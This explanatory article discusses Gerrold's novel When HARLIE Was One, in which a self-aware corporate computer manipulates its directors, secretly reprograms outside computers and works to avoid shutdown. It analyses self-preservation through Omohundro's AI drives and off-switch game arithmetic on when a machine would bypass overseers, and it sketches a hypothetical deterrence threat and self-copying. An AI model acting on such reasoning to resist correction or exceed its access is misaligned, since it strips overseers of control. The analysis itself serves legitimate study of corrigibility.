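# When HARLIE Was One: a corporate AI argues against its own shutdown

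## What is When HARLIE Was One?

*When HARLIE Was One* is a 1972 science fiction novel by the American writer David Gerrold. It is about a self-aware computer, the psychologist who looks after it, and a company that wants to switch it off and sell the parts. Gerrold rewrote the book in 1988, and the two versions differ even in what the computer's name stands for.

Gerrold, a Chicagoan born in 1944, came to fiction through television. Within days of the first *Star Trek* broadcast in September 1966, he wrote a 60-page outline for the series. The producer Gene L. Coon turned it down but was willing to see more ideas, and one of the next five became "The Trouble with Tribbles", Gerrold's best-known script. Another, which never reached the screen, had Captain Kirk playing chess against an advanced intelligence with his crew as the pieces, much as HARLIE maneuvers the people around him. Gerrold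 was 25 when HARLIE first appeared in print.

### From magazine to book

HARLIE first appeared in *Galaxy*, an American science fiction magazine. Telltale Books' *Oracle for a White Rabbit*, an entry in an online catalogue, dates the first story to December 1969. The catalogue dates "The God Machine" to May 1970, "The Trouble with G.O.D." to May-June 1972 and "For G.O.D.'s Sake" to July-August 1972. All four are novelettes, which are longer than a short story but much shorter than a novel. "The Trouble with G.O.D." seems to be a play on the title "The Trouble with Tribbles".

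*Galaxy* had a modest audience, with an average circulation of 51,479, according to Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, December 1969*, from an online bibliography, which also lists a price of 60 cents for 164 pages. Ejler Jakobsson, who edited all four issues, had spent years away from science fiction. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy, September 1972* (2014), he probably didn't know much about what other writers were then doing, but he had two able assistants, Judy-Lynn Benjamin and Lester del Rey.

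"Oracle for a White Rabbit" shows how the series worked. According to a blog review, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), the story opens with the psychologist, Dr. David Auberson, typing a message to ask HARLIE what is wrong. HARLIE replies with a poem that begins "CIRCLES ARE FULL AND COME BACK TO THE START". It has been distorting its own senses, as a person might with a drug, because it wants to understand people and suspects that reason alone will not be enough. Auberson is exasperated because HARLIE was designed to be rational. At the end HARLIE asks what the programmer's purpose is, if the purpose of the thing programmed is to be rational.

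The reviewer thought the stories read like fragments of a novel, and the dates partly support this. Two years separate the second story from the third, and the last two appeared in the same spring and summer as the book. Gerrold had probably finished the novel by then, so *Galaxy*'s readers were getting pieces of it early. Bibliographies class the novel as a "fix-up", science fiction's term for a novel assembled from published stories.

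Different listings date the first edition to July, August or October 1972. The copyright page of the Ballantine paperback, transcribed in Author Wars' *When Harlie Was One*, clears up most of the confusion. It lists both "Book Club Edition: July, 1972" and "First Printing: October, 1972". Author Wars notes that the second printing, from March 1975, repeats both dates. The book-club edition was a 247-page hardcover priced at $1.49, published under Nelson Doubleday, the imprint Doubleday used for books it published originally for its clubs. Nothing in the volume identifies it as a first edition, but Author Wars reports that the bibliographer L. W. Currey accepts it as one.

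The August date comes from the club's own calendar. The 2 September 1972 issue of the fanzine Son of the WSFA Journal listed the novel as the Doubleday Science Fiction Book Club's August selection and as a Ballantine original for October. The club needed copies in July to offer the book in August, so the July and August dates agree well enough.

The novel was published as an American book-club hardcover in July 1972, then as a 279-page American paperback in October. Some listings also give a British first edition from Nelson Doubleday in August 1972, but this is probably the same hardcover listed under the wrong country. A bookseller's record, Biblio's *WHEN HARLIE WAS ONE*, places the Nelson Doubleday volume in Garden City, the New York town where the American club had its address. Author Wars' *Oracle for a White Rabbit* records that a British printing of *Galaxy* carried the first story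 in January 1970.

### Awards and reviews

The novel did better than the stories had, with three award nominations but no wins. Telltale Books lists it as a finalist for the 1972 Nebula Award, which professional science fiction writers vote on, and the 1973 Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. Fantastic Fiction's *When Harlie Was One* also lists a nomination for the 1973 Locus Award.

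Reviews began with the paperback. David G. Hartwell covered the book in *Locus*, then a ten-page fanzine, on 27 October 1972, according to Author Wars. Theodore Sturgeon, a leading science fiction writer, reviewed it in *Galaxy* in an issue that Author Wars dates to January-February 1973. He wrote that the novel "carries a good freight of social and psychological insight", which praises its treatment of people more than of machinery. The praise carries somewhat less weight because *Galaxy* had published all four of the HARLIE stories and Sturgeon's column covered books quickly, with ten in September 1972 by Black Gate's count. The fan critic Richard Delap had already complained in *Son of the WSFA Journal* (1972) that Sturgeon was covering too many books in too little space.

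The 2019 blog review gives a better sense of what the book is like to read. Most of the book is discussion, and a reader who wants a conventional story may lose patience. The reviewer liked the discussion but thought some of HARLIE's conclusions sounded more like Gerrold's own than those of an unbiased computer. This matters when HARLIE wins an argument, because Gerrold also wrote the opposing side.

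### The company and its people

The story is set in the late twentieth century, in the laboratories of Human Analogue Computers, a firm with branches across the United States. The cast below follows Novotny's *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), the fullest published summary of the plot.

Auberson, a research psychologist, runs the project. He is HARLIE's mentor and the person HARLIE talks to most. Don Handley is the design engineer who works beside him. Dorne, whose first name the novel doesn't give, is the polished chairman of the board of directors. Carl Elzer, the newest director, is efficient and greedy, and he is the first to propose shutting HARLIE down. Auberson becomes romantically involved with Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary. Dr. Stanley Kroft is a brilliant research scientist who isn't part of the project day to day, but HARLIE could not exist without his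 work.

Of these people, only Auberson and Handley treat HARLIE as a colleague. Dorne and Elzer, who can end the project, know it mainly as a very large expense. Elzer plans to sell the components to recover some of the stockholders' money.

### The machine

In the novel, HARLIE is the first computer that is aware of itself and can write its own programs. In the 1972 text, the name stands for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents. "Robot" is misleading because HARLIE is a computer with no mobile body, but the rest describes the design fairly well. HARLIE is built as an analogue of human thinking and takes in some equivalent of the input a person gets from life. Auberson has to raise HARLIE as well as run it, and the title gives its age as one would give a child's.

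The "hyper-state" process, which Kroft invented, sets HARLIE apart from an ordinary computer. The name presumably plays on "solid-state", then the usual term for electronics that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Hyper-state is fictional, and its ownership matters more to the story than its engineering. Novotny credits the process with making a self-aware machine possible. Kroft, who is not on the project team, therefore has a personal interest in whether HARLIE survives.

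People talk with HARLIE by typing. Auberson enters a line at a keyboard and HARLIE types an answer, so Auberson has only the words to go on. HARLIE's character still comes through. Ballantine's advertising copy, which Son of the WSFA Journal reprinted, described the computer as "chortling in his circuits" over its own verse and wanting to take up philosophy, theology and music. According to Worlds Without End's synopsis of *When Harlie Was One*, HARLIE has ethics but, by its own admission, no morals.

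### Computers about 1970

When Gerrold wrote, it was already possible to hold a typed conversation with a computer, although most people had never done so. A large computer of the period filled a room and was far too expensive to leave idle while it waited for one person. The older way of sharing one was batch processing, in which users handed in their programs, often on punched cards, operators ran them one after another, and the results came back on paper hours or days later. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had complained about this in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which asked readers to imagine directing a battle on such a schedule. The commander states his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate the answer and prints it on a sheet of paper 20 feet long.

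Time-sharing was the alternative, and by 1970 it was a commercial business. The computer gave each user a small slice of its time in turn, switching so quickly that everyone seemed to have the machine to themselves. Users could connect from outside the building over the ordinary telephone network, using a teletypewriter, a keyboard and printer that sent and received characters over a wire. The user dialled the computer's number, and a modem at each end turned the characters into tones that a telephone line could carry, and back again. A common model of teletypewriter printed about ten characters a second.

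Two computers could exchange data over the same telephone lines. Usually a person still had to dial the number, but an auto-dial link let a computer place its own calls. A caller could reach a great many computers this way, given the number and a way past the password. Gerrold used this for HARLIE's dealings with the outside world, and for a program called VIRUS that copies itself from one computer to another by telephone.

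### The plot

In Novotny's account, HARLIE keeps breaking off into strange poetry, and Auberson and Handley try to find out why. The reason is that it is trying to understand human beings. It asks Auberson what human existence is for, and he has no answer. Meanwhile, Elzer and Dorne consider shutting HARLIE down. They assign Auberson to prove that it can make a profit, though they have already made up their minds.

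Auberson then learns that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. It has also been matchmaking between him and Annie Stimson, and writing in secret to Kroft. Auberson and Handley begin to fear that HARLIE is out of control. HARLIE has taken the demand for a profit seriously. It causes an uproar in the branches by having the company's printers produce 180,000 feet of specifications for the G.O.D. machine (Graphic Omniscient Device), a computer that would give it access to all knowledge.

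Auberson goes into the decisive board meeting sure that HARLIE will be shut down. But Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder, and he bullies the directors into accepting the project, which keeps HARLIE running. It emerges afterwards that the G.O.D. machine will be useful mainly to HARLIE, which has been manipulating events all along. Auberson then considers whether humanity needs a new game to play.

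## Why does the company want HARLIE off, and why does HARLIE want to stay on?

The company wants HARLIE off because the project loses money. Novotny's summary, which uses the 1972 version of HARLIE's name, describes Elzer and Dorne as nervous about the "huge capital outlay" behind it. HARLIE's reasons for wanting to stay on are harder to establish, because accounts of the novel mostly describe what HARLIE does and report very little of what it says about being shut down.

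### The case for switching HARLIE off

Elzer's economic objection is a good one, though the novel makes him easy to dismiss. *Book Review*, an essay on the 1988 text, describes him as a straw-man villain. Its reviewer still identified with him about as much as with Auberson, and was relieved that one character raised a serious objection, "even if only an economic one".

The money already spent is the weakest part of the case for shutting HARLIE down, because the company can't get it back whether HARLIE runs or not. If the directors sell HARLIE's parts now, they recover the price of the parts. If they wait a year, they pay another year's running costs and will probably get less for the older parts. Waiting makes sense only if HARLIE has a good enough chance of earning more than the company gives up by waiting, and when Elzer makes his proposal, nobody has shown how HARLIE could earn anything.

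The resale value is more doubtful. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, commented on the book in a letter to Gerrold, now in SAILDART (1976), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. He found HARLIE's "judgment units" implausible because a computer's basic components matter little compared with its higher-level programming. If he was right, a buyer of HARLIE's parts would get fairly ordinary hardware, and the company would throw away the programming, which was the hard part to make. HARLIE writes its own programs, so the staff couldn't simply write them again.

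HARLIE's spells of strange poetry help Elzer's case, because the company set out to build a rational machine and customers who pay for answers won't want poetry. One explanation is that the spells are a kind of research, since HARLIE wants to understand irrational people. Worlds Without End gives another in its synopsis, where HARLIE goes on "mind-bending jags for the pleasure of it". If so, the stockholders are paying for HARLIE's entertainment. Either way, HARLIE causes the spells itself, so an engineer can't stop them by replacing a faulty part.

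In the 1988 text, Elzer asks whether HARLIE is sane. *Book Review* complains that the way he asks leaves the reader unsure whether to take him seriously, but his question is probably the best one anyone on the board could ask. The directors can check a sum, but not a plan that only HARLIE is clever enough to draw up. They would have to trust its judgment, and HARLIE deliberately distorts its own senses, which gives them some reason not to. They have the same reason to doubt anything it says in its own defense.

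According to the 2019 blog review, HARLIE later has to find a way to support itself and does so by controlling other computers. People then want it off because they are frightened of it. Making a profit would have answered the first complaint, but it does not address this fear and may make it worse.

One argument against shutting HARLIE down is that it may be a person. Novotny's account doesn't include this among the directors' concerns, but according to a reader's summary on BookWyrm, a book-reviewing site, the project's backers have to take the question seriously. If HARLIE is conscious, disconnecting it is murder, and keeping it at work for the company amounts to slavery.

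### A test that can't change the decision

By the time Auberson has to prove that HARLIE can turn a profit, Dorne and Elzer have already decided, in Novotny's words, to "pull HARLIE's plug", and no result would change their minds. Novotny doesn't explain why they demand proof anyway. The most likely reason is that they could then tell the stockholders that the project had its chance.

Auberson isn't impartial either. In the 1988 text, the idea of HARLIE's death sends him into a deep depression. He badly wants HARLIE to live, and the company has asked him to make HARLIE's case to two men who have decided to shut it down.

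McCarthy's letter suggests a better procedure, which is to start by asking such a machine to estimate the consequences of various policies for its own use, and to ask for "pictures - not just evaluations". The directors could have asked HARLIE to describe the company five years on if they sold the parts, rented out HARLIE's time, or kept it purely for research. HARLIE has a stake in the answer, so its opinion of which policy is best would be worth little, but other people could check the details of its descriptions and make up their own minds.

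Novotny reports no such conversation. HARLIE's specifications for the G.O.D. machine include detailed instructions for carrying out the project, so the company gets a single finished plan from HARLIE, which has a stake in the outcome, and has no alternatives to compare it with.

### What HARLIE wants

In Novotny's summary, the two reviews and the published descriptions of the book, HARLIE's survival is at stake, but none of them quotes HARLIE as saying that it is afraid to die. Simon & Schuster, which distributes the 2014 reissue, advertises "HARILIE's [sic] fight to stay alive", but those are a publisher's words. The dread that *Book Review* describes is Auberson's, and the evidence doesn't show that HARLIE shares it.

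The accounts are much clearer about HARLIE's other wants. It wants to solve problems and to understand people. The second want is already present in the 1969 *Galaxy* story, and the blog review of that story mentions no threat to switch HARLIE off. In the 1988 text, HARLIE says it wants to serve humanity, but *Book Review* concludes from its conduct that it really wants the power to choose which services humanity gets. The BookWyrm summary adds freedom, since HARLIE has to find a way to be both financially viable and free.

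HARLIE also seems to value companionship. *Book Review* reports that HARLIE is the only character to realize that the G.O.D. machine would make it as remote from people as God is. HARLIE dislikes the prospect because it would lose what connection it has with Auberson, Handley and the others.

### Survival as an end and as a means

Self-preservation is an end for a system that wants to go on existing for its own sake, and an instrumental goal for one that wants to go on existing because it has something else to do and can't do it while switched off. Both kinds of system may resist shutdown in exactly the same way, so an observer can't tell which kind a system is from its resistance alone.

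The standard argument for the instrumental kind came 36 years after the novel, in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives", including one toward protecting themselves. A system that pursues a goal compares the futures its actions could lead to. Less of the goal usually gets done if somebody switches the system off, so it will prefer futures where it is still running, almost regardless of what the goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell shortens this to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line he and his co-authors repeat in a paper on switching robots off.

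Omohundro derived other drives in the same way. Systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. HARLIE fits this description rather well, since the G.O.D. machine would improve it enormously and the outside computers it takes over are resources.

McCarthy, by contrast, thought that human motives came from our evolution from animals, and that a program would have them only if someone deliberately put them in. He told Gerrold that computers "should not mind being turned off" and should mind nothing except harming humans. He was probably right about fear, which is an animal's motive, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on fear. It applies even to McCarthy's exception, because a computer that minds harm to humans and expects to prevent some has a reason to stay on.

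It has also proved difficult to build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt by Nate Soares and others to adjust a machine's goals so that it would allow a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, this produced a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

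*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's argument, as its title suggests. It summarizes the argument as the claim that for goal-seeking systems the goals will always justify the means, so a chess computer would threaten anything that kept it from winning. But Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could build in limits, and HARLIE's designers may have built in too few.

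LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case that would help show whether HARLIE values survival for its own sake or as a means to another goal. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself so that it doesn't get in the stronger one's way. A system that valued survival for its own sake would refuse.

HARLIE comes close to facing this choice, because it designs a machine more powerful than itself. If it only wanted somebody to solve humanity's problems, it could have designed a successor and let the company sell HARLIE's parts. Instead it designs a machine that is useful mainly to HARLIE.

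This could be evidence that HARLIE values survival as an end, or HARLIE could want to survive because it has a goal that no one else can achieve for it. Another machine can cure a disease on HARLIE's behalf, but it can't do HARLIE's understanding for it, just as one person can't learn French for another. If HARLIE wants to understand people and the world for itself, it has to keep running.

The G.O.D. machine would also be an odd choice for a computer that only wanted to survive. A modest product with a quick return would have met the demand for a profit at less risk. Instead, HARLIE proposes an enormous machine, causes an uproar across the company's branches, and in Novotny's words "seemingly has overlooked the chaos" that results. It goes ahead even though it expects the machine to leave it lonelier. HARLIE probably also wants what the machine will let it know and do.

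The scenes therefore better support instrumental self-preservation, in which HARLIE wants to stay on to further its own understanding. They don't rule out self-preservation for its own sake. If Worlds Without End is right that HARLIE takes pleasure in its jags, it could simply want more of a life it enjoys.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game between a human and a robot to study when a machine would have a reason to let people do this. The robot tries to do what is good for the human but isn't sure what that is.

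The robot moves first. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch, it can propose an action and wait for an answer, or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the human knows how good the proposed action is, while the robot has only a belief about it.

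If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the human will allow a good action and block a bad one. As long as the robot thinks the action could be either, waiting is strictly better than the alternatives.

Real overseers make mistakes, and a made-up example shows how many the robot can tolerate. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that keeping it running is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that doing so is worth -10. Its overseers give the wrong answer with probability e.

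| What the machine does | If running is worth +10 (60%) | If running is worth -10 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without permission | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to overseers who never err | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to overseers who err with probability e | 10 × (1 - e) | -10 × e | 6 - 10e |

Deferring is worth 6 - 10e, where e is the overseers' error rate, and acting alone is worth 2, so the machine does better by deferring when e is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 4 if the overseers are wrong one time in five, but only 1 if they are wrong half the time, in which case the machine does better by going ahead.

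The limit of 0.4 equals the machine's own chance of being wrong about itself, as it always does when the stakes are equal. A machine that is 90% sure it should keep running will defer only to overseers who err less than one time in ten. Confidence therefore makes a machine hard to correct, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concluded. They also found that a machine that is less sure of itself than it should be defers more readily but produces less value, and that this loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

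The paper's example of a bad overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child pressing the switch would be almost no evidence that the car was driving badly.

They also give a formula for the advantage of deferring, for a machine whose belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve:

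Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the machine's best guess at the value, and σ² measures how unsure it is. E[π′] measures how much the overseer's chance of saying yes increases as the true value rises. Pr(C) is the chance that the overseer overrules the machine's best guess. The first part is what the machine gains from a well-informed answer, and the second is what it would lose if the answer had nothing to do with the facts. If the overseer ignores the facts, the first part is zero and only the loss remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being shut down by such an overseer to a lightning strike.

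### A board that has made up its mind

The paper on the game doesn't discuss the novel, so applying the game to HARLIE's board is an interpretation. Dorne and Elzer intend to say no whatever Auberson proves. On the machine's figures in the example, an overseer who always says no is wrong 60% of the time, so e is 0.6. Deferring is then worth 0, the same as switching itself off, while acting without permission is still worth 2.

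This makes the rigged test more dangerous than it looks. The machine in the example wants only what is good for people, doesn't fear death, and is far from certain that it deserves to run. It would defer to an honest board that was right four times out of five, but it has a reason to bypass a board whose answer doesn't depend on the evidence. By deciding in advance, Dorne and Elzer remove the main reason HARLIE could have had to accept their decision.

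Excusing HARLIE on these grounds is a problem because HARLIE has to estimate e for itself, and a computer that wants to stay on has a motive to believe that its overseers are fools. In the story this suspicion happens to be correct, but another machine could be just as suspicious of a fair-minded board, and we would have to excuse it by the same arithmetic.

The two sides also use different standards. The directors answer to stockholders and count profit, while HARLIE says it serves humanity. Even an honest board could be wrong quite often about what is good for humanity, because nobody has asked it to decide that. And if HARLIE mainly wants to understand things for itself, it differs from the robot in the game, which benefits from a human's answer because it wants what the human wants.

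HARLIE's solution is to influence the people who give the answer, which isn't among the robot's three choices. By the same arithmetic, overseers who approve regardless of the facts are wrong 40% of the time, so deferring to them is worth 2, the same as acting without permission. When Kroft bullies the directors into approving the G.O.D. machine, HARLIE gets their permission, but nobody has learned anything about whether HARLIE ought to be running.

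## How does HARLIE reach other computers by telephone?

HARLIE reaches other computers over telephone lines, and once connected it can change their programs. The 1972 text describes this kind of intrusion in a conversation about VIRUS, a program written by somebody else that had already caused a good deal of trouble. HARLIE does some of what VIRUS does, but apparently not the part that would let it survive the loss of its own hardware.

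### The VIRUS program

In the newsgroup post *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, the security researcher Steven Bellovin (1992) quoted the conversation at length from the original version. One character asks whether another remembers VIRUS, and the other vaguely recalls a computer disease or malfunction. The first explains that somebody loads VIRUS into a computer with an auto-dial link, which then dials telephone numbers at random until it connects to another computer with an auto-dial. VIRUS reprograms the second computer with a VIRUS program of its own and erases itself from the first. The second computer then dials until it finds a third.

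As written, VIRUS moves from machine to machine without leaving a copy behind, so there is only ever one. The name is a poor fit at first because a real virus, as the character has just explained, forces a cell to produce more viruses.

Then copies appear without the self-erase order. The character blames garbling in transmission, "perhaps a faulty phone link or a premature disconnection". This is the most convincing detail in the conversation, because the order came at the end of the program, which would be lost if the call dropped too soon. The damaged copy still dials and reprograms other machines but no longer erases itself afterwards, so the calling machine and the one it called are both infected and go on dialing.

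A made-up example shows how much the missing order matters. Suppose a region has ten million possible telephone numbers, and 1,000 of them lead to a computer that VIRUS can enter. One call in 10,000 succeeds, so a computer making one call a minute takes about a week to find the next one. After ten weeks, the original VIRUS has passed through about ten machines and occupies one. The number of damaged copies roughly doubles every week at first, and after ten weeks they occupy most of the 1,000 computers.

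The man who wrote VIRUS also added "a few little extra goodies", which the character declines to describe, and wrote a second program, VACCINE, which he sold as protection against VIRUS. The scheme works better after the mutation, because a program that visits one machine at a time has few victims, and they can wait for it to leave. HARLIE also has to show a profit and could have sold protection against itself in the same way, but nothing in the published accounts of the plot suggests that it tries.

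The character then says that a person with such a program could raid any computer for information without any possibility of being detected, or have VIRUS falsify another computer's records or scramble them at random. The claim about detection is hard to believe. In the example above, VIRUS makes about 10,000 calls for every computer it finds, and most of them ring phones in homes or offices. The owner of the dialing computer would also have a telephone line that was always busy and, eventually, an unusual phone bill.

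Bellovin preferred not to comment on Gerrold's knowledge of computers, but thought he had described the program clearly enough for it to count as a virus. He explained that, in the usual terminology, a virus lives in a program, while a worm lives in a computer and spreads over a network. Gerrold's VIRUS is closer to a worm, though Bellovin didn't think the difference was essential.

### Was the passage in the 1972 book?

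Tim May (1994) recalled in a Cypherpunks mailing list reply, *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, that the passage wasn't in the first printing. He remembered interviews in which Gerrold described cutting the section on viruses from his manuscript. According to May, Gerrold and his publishers put some of it back in later printings, after John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* had made a popular subject of self-spreading programs, which Brunner called "tapeworms".

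If May was right, Gerrold's passage reached readers after Brunner's book and deserves less credit as a prediction. People cared about this because of the Morris worm, a program that disrupted thousands of computers on the internet in November 1988. Brunner got much of the attention afterwards, including a Los Angeles Times article headed *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?* May had read about Gerrold's cuts around that time. He admitted that he had no citations, that his old copy was packed away, and that his memory might be faulty.

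The Oxford English Dictionary's first citation for "virus" in computing is the 1972 novel, according to O'Toole (2023), in *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The dictionary's quotation matches Bellovin's. This is evidence against May, but it isn't conclusive, because an editor who used a later printing could still have dated the quotation 1972. Bellovin's own copy raises the same difficulty. Bellovin (2003), in *Re: Bell Labs or Microsoft security?*, again put Gerrold ahead of Brunner, but he relied on the Library of Congress catalog, which dates the book but can't show whether it contained the passage.

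Two newspaper articles, from 20 June and 18 September 1973, are better evidence. O'Toole judged that both were clearly inspired by Gerrold's story. The September article, in the *Shreveport Journal*, describes a man who expects to "make a bundle" by selling a vaccine that cures the computer virus and prevents reinfection. His plan is very close to the VACCINE scheme, and the article appeared two years before Brunner's novel. The second paperback printing did not come out until 1975, so anyone who read the novel in 1973 had either the first printing or the book-club hardcover.

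May saw one possible sign that the passage was inserted later. In it, the character mentions a science fiction writer who once wrote a story about VIRUS, and May thought this might mean Brunner. But *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* (Mullins, 2019) points to an earlier story with a program named VIRUS, Gregory Benford's "The Scarred Man", from the May 1970 issue of the magazine *Venture*. Gerrold could have had Benford in mind in 1972, so the remark is no reason to date the passage after 1975. O'Toole found that a North Carolina newspaper had already used "virus" for an ordinary computer fault in 1964.

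Benford's story also makes the newspaper evidence a little weaker, since a journalist might have taken the idea from him, or from *Galaxy*. O'Toole found no "virus" in the HARLIE stories of 1969 and 1970, but he didn't know of the two from 1972. The passage may also have been in only one of the two 1972 editions, which could be settled by checking a copy of each. Still, it was very probably in the book from the start. The dictionary and the newspapers both point to 1972, and the only contrary evidence is a recollection that May himself didn't trust.

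### What was possible in 1972

The technology for HARLIE's auto-dial link existed in the 1960s, when the Bell System was already offering businesses an automatic calling unit for their computers. It is harder to say what a computer could do once another one answered.

*Automatic Neutron PSD Transmission from a Process Computer to a Timeshare System* (Bullock and Sides, 1977) describes a legitimate call of this kind. A computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee monitored a nuclear reactor, and the staff wanted the measurements on a larger machine, a PDP-10. They had been punching the data onto paper tape and carrying it over. In the new system, the reactor's computer collected 56 sets of measurements and then telephoned the PDP-10. It logged in as an ordinary time-sharing user, sent the data, logged out and hung up. The report came out five years after the novel, but both models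 of computer dated from the 1960s, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably have done the same in 1972.

This took a lot of preparation at both ends. Bullock and Sides had to write programs for the PDP-10 to receive and unpack the data, because the two machines stored numbers in units of different lengths. VIRUS would have faced a harder compatibility problem, because different makes of computer used different instructions. It couldn't have run on most of the machines it reached unless it carried a version for each. It would also have needed a password, or a flaw that let it in without one. The PDP-10 only stored the data it received, but to take over a machine, VIRUS would have had to get the machine to run what it received as a program.

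The Oak Ridge system also had a defense against the accident that makes VIRUS multiply. After every 48 numbers, the sender transmitted a checksum, a total that the receiver compared with its own. If the totals differed, the PDP-10 requested the same batch again, and after several failures the sender stopped trying. A VIRUS with this precaution would have discarded a garbled copy instead of running it. Its author either didn't think of a checksum or didn't bother to add one, which is believable for a man writing a nuisance program.

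Programs could already spread between similar computers that their owners had connected. In Communications of the ACM's *Future Tense*, Benford, a physicist and novelist, recalls writing a few lines of Fortran in 1969 that attached themselves to other programs sent over ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. By the next day, they had turned up in a lot of unrelated code, and he wrote a memo warning that somebody could do the same with worse intentions. *The Scarred Man Returns*, an introduction to a reprint of his story, also traces it to his ARPANET work. He may have the date or the network wrong, because ARPANET connected only four sites at the end of 1969 and his laboratory wasn't one of them.

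A safer example is Creeper, which Bob Thomas, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote in about 1971. It traveled over ARPANET between PDP-10s, printing "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can!" A second program, Reaper, traveled the network erasing it. The first version of Creeper moved without leaving a copy behind, and a later version multiplied. Gerrold's fictional program developed in much the same way, though the change to Creeper was deliberate.

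Gerrold's description of the telephone calls and self-copying was sound, but he was much too optimistic about breaking into strange computers picked at random. HARLIE makes such break-ins a little more plausible than they would be with a fixed program, which fails on any machine it doesn't fit. A computer that writes its own programs could study an unfamiliar machine over several calls and write a program to suit it.

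### What HARLIE does outside the laboratory

HARLIE reprograms computers outside the company, writes secretly to Kroft, and gets the company to print the G.O.D. machine's specifications. Novotny doesn't describe HARLIE reading other people's files, but if it can rewrite another computer's programs, it could presumably read that computer's records too.

Like VIRUS, HARLIE uses the telephone to change other people's computers. The main difference is that HARLIE has purposes. VIRUS calls numbers at random and does the same thing wherever it gets in, whereas HARLIE writes to one particular scientist. VIRUS also leaves its current machine when it enters another, but HARLIE stays in the laboratory and works remotely, so Auberson and Handley have a chance of catching it.

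Auberson finds out about the outside connections first and the letters to Kroft later. Novotny suspects that HARLIE meant Auberson to find out, and puts "discovers" in quotation marks when describing how Auberson finds the letters. He suspects this because HARLIE is so obviously matchmaking between Auberson and Annie Stimson that it seems to want Auberson to know what it is doing.

The matchmaking is fairly weak evidence, because HARLIE might simply be bad at it or see no reason to hide something it considers kind. The printing is even weaker evidence, since nobody could hide 34 miles of paper. The reprogramming is stronger evidence. If a computer can do this undetected, as the character in the VIRUS conversation believes, then HARLIE either made a mistake or let Auberson find out. But the character was probably wrong that it would go undetected, and HARLIE's calls would also have shown up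 on somebody's phone bill.

HARLIE also risked losing the support of Auberson and Handley, its only friends in the company. The discovery frightened them both. HARLIE might have done better to keep quiet, unless it wanted them to see how capable it was or cared about being honest with Auberson in particular.

If HARLIE did plan the discovery, it revealed only some of its secrets. Auberson learns that HARLIE and Kroft have been writing to each other, yet he still goes into the board meeting expecting to lose. He can't tell from the letters how much Kroft can do there. Being open about some secrets can make people less likely to look for others, so even if HARLIE wanted to be found out, that doesn't prove it was being honest.

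### Access, control and copying

Access, control and self-copying are easy to confuse in HARLIE's case because all three can begin with the same telephone call. A computer has access to another machine when it can connect to it and exchange data, and control when it can change what the other machine does. It has copied itself when a working version of it runs on the other machine and no longer needs the original.

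| | Access | Control | Copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge reactor computer | Yes, as an ordinary user | No | No |
| VIRUS as written | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it erases the original |
| VIRUS after the mutation | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it keeps the original |
| HARLIE in the 1972 plot | Yes | Yes | None reported |

The difference between access, control and copying matters most when somebody switches off the original. HARLIE would immediately lose access to other computers. The machines it had reprogrammed would keep running their altered programs, but HARLIE could no longer direct them. Only a copy would still be HARLIE, so without one, HARLIE would end when Elzer sold its parts, even if it had controlled every computer in the country.

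HARLIE could also have used its control of outside computers to deter the shutdown. It could have set them to destroy their records unless it telephoned every day, and then told the directors. Novotny reports no such threat. Making one would have been risky, because it would have given the directors a much better reason than money to want HARLIE shut down.

### Could HARLIE live somewhere else?

The ordinary computers at the other end of the line could run programs that HARLIE wrote, but HARLIE itself probably couldn't have survived on them. Its self-awareness may depend on hardware built with Kroft's hyper-state process.

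The plot also makes more sense if HARLIE can't copy itself to another computer by telephone. Auberson knows before the board meeting that HARLIE can reprogram outside computers, and he is still sure it is doomed, so he apparently doesn't expect it to escape that way. HARLIE has misled him about other things, so he could be wrong, but HARLIE's conduct supports his view. It would have had much less need to win over the board if it had a spare copy somewhere safe.

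The best argument on the other side is McCarthy's view that programming matters far more than components. If he is right, a large enough ordinary computer should be able to run HARLIE, perhaps slowly. The telephone would then be the bottleneck. A good modem of the period could send perhaps 300 characters a second. If HARLIE's programs and memories came to 100 million characters, roughly what one large disk pack held, the transfer would take just under four days. If they came to a trillion, which may be a better estimate for an imitation of a human mind, it would take more than a century. Spreading HARLIE over many smaller machines wouldn't help much, because they would have to work together over the same slow lines.

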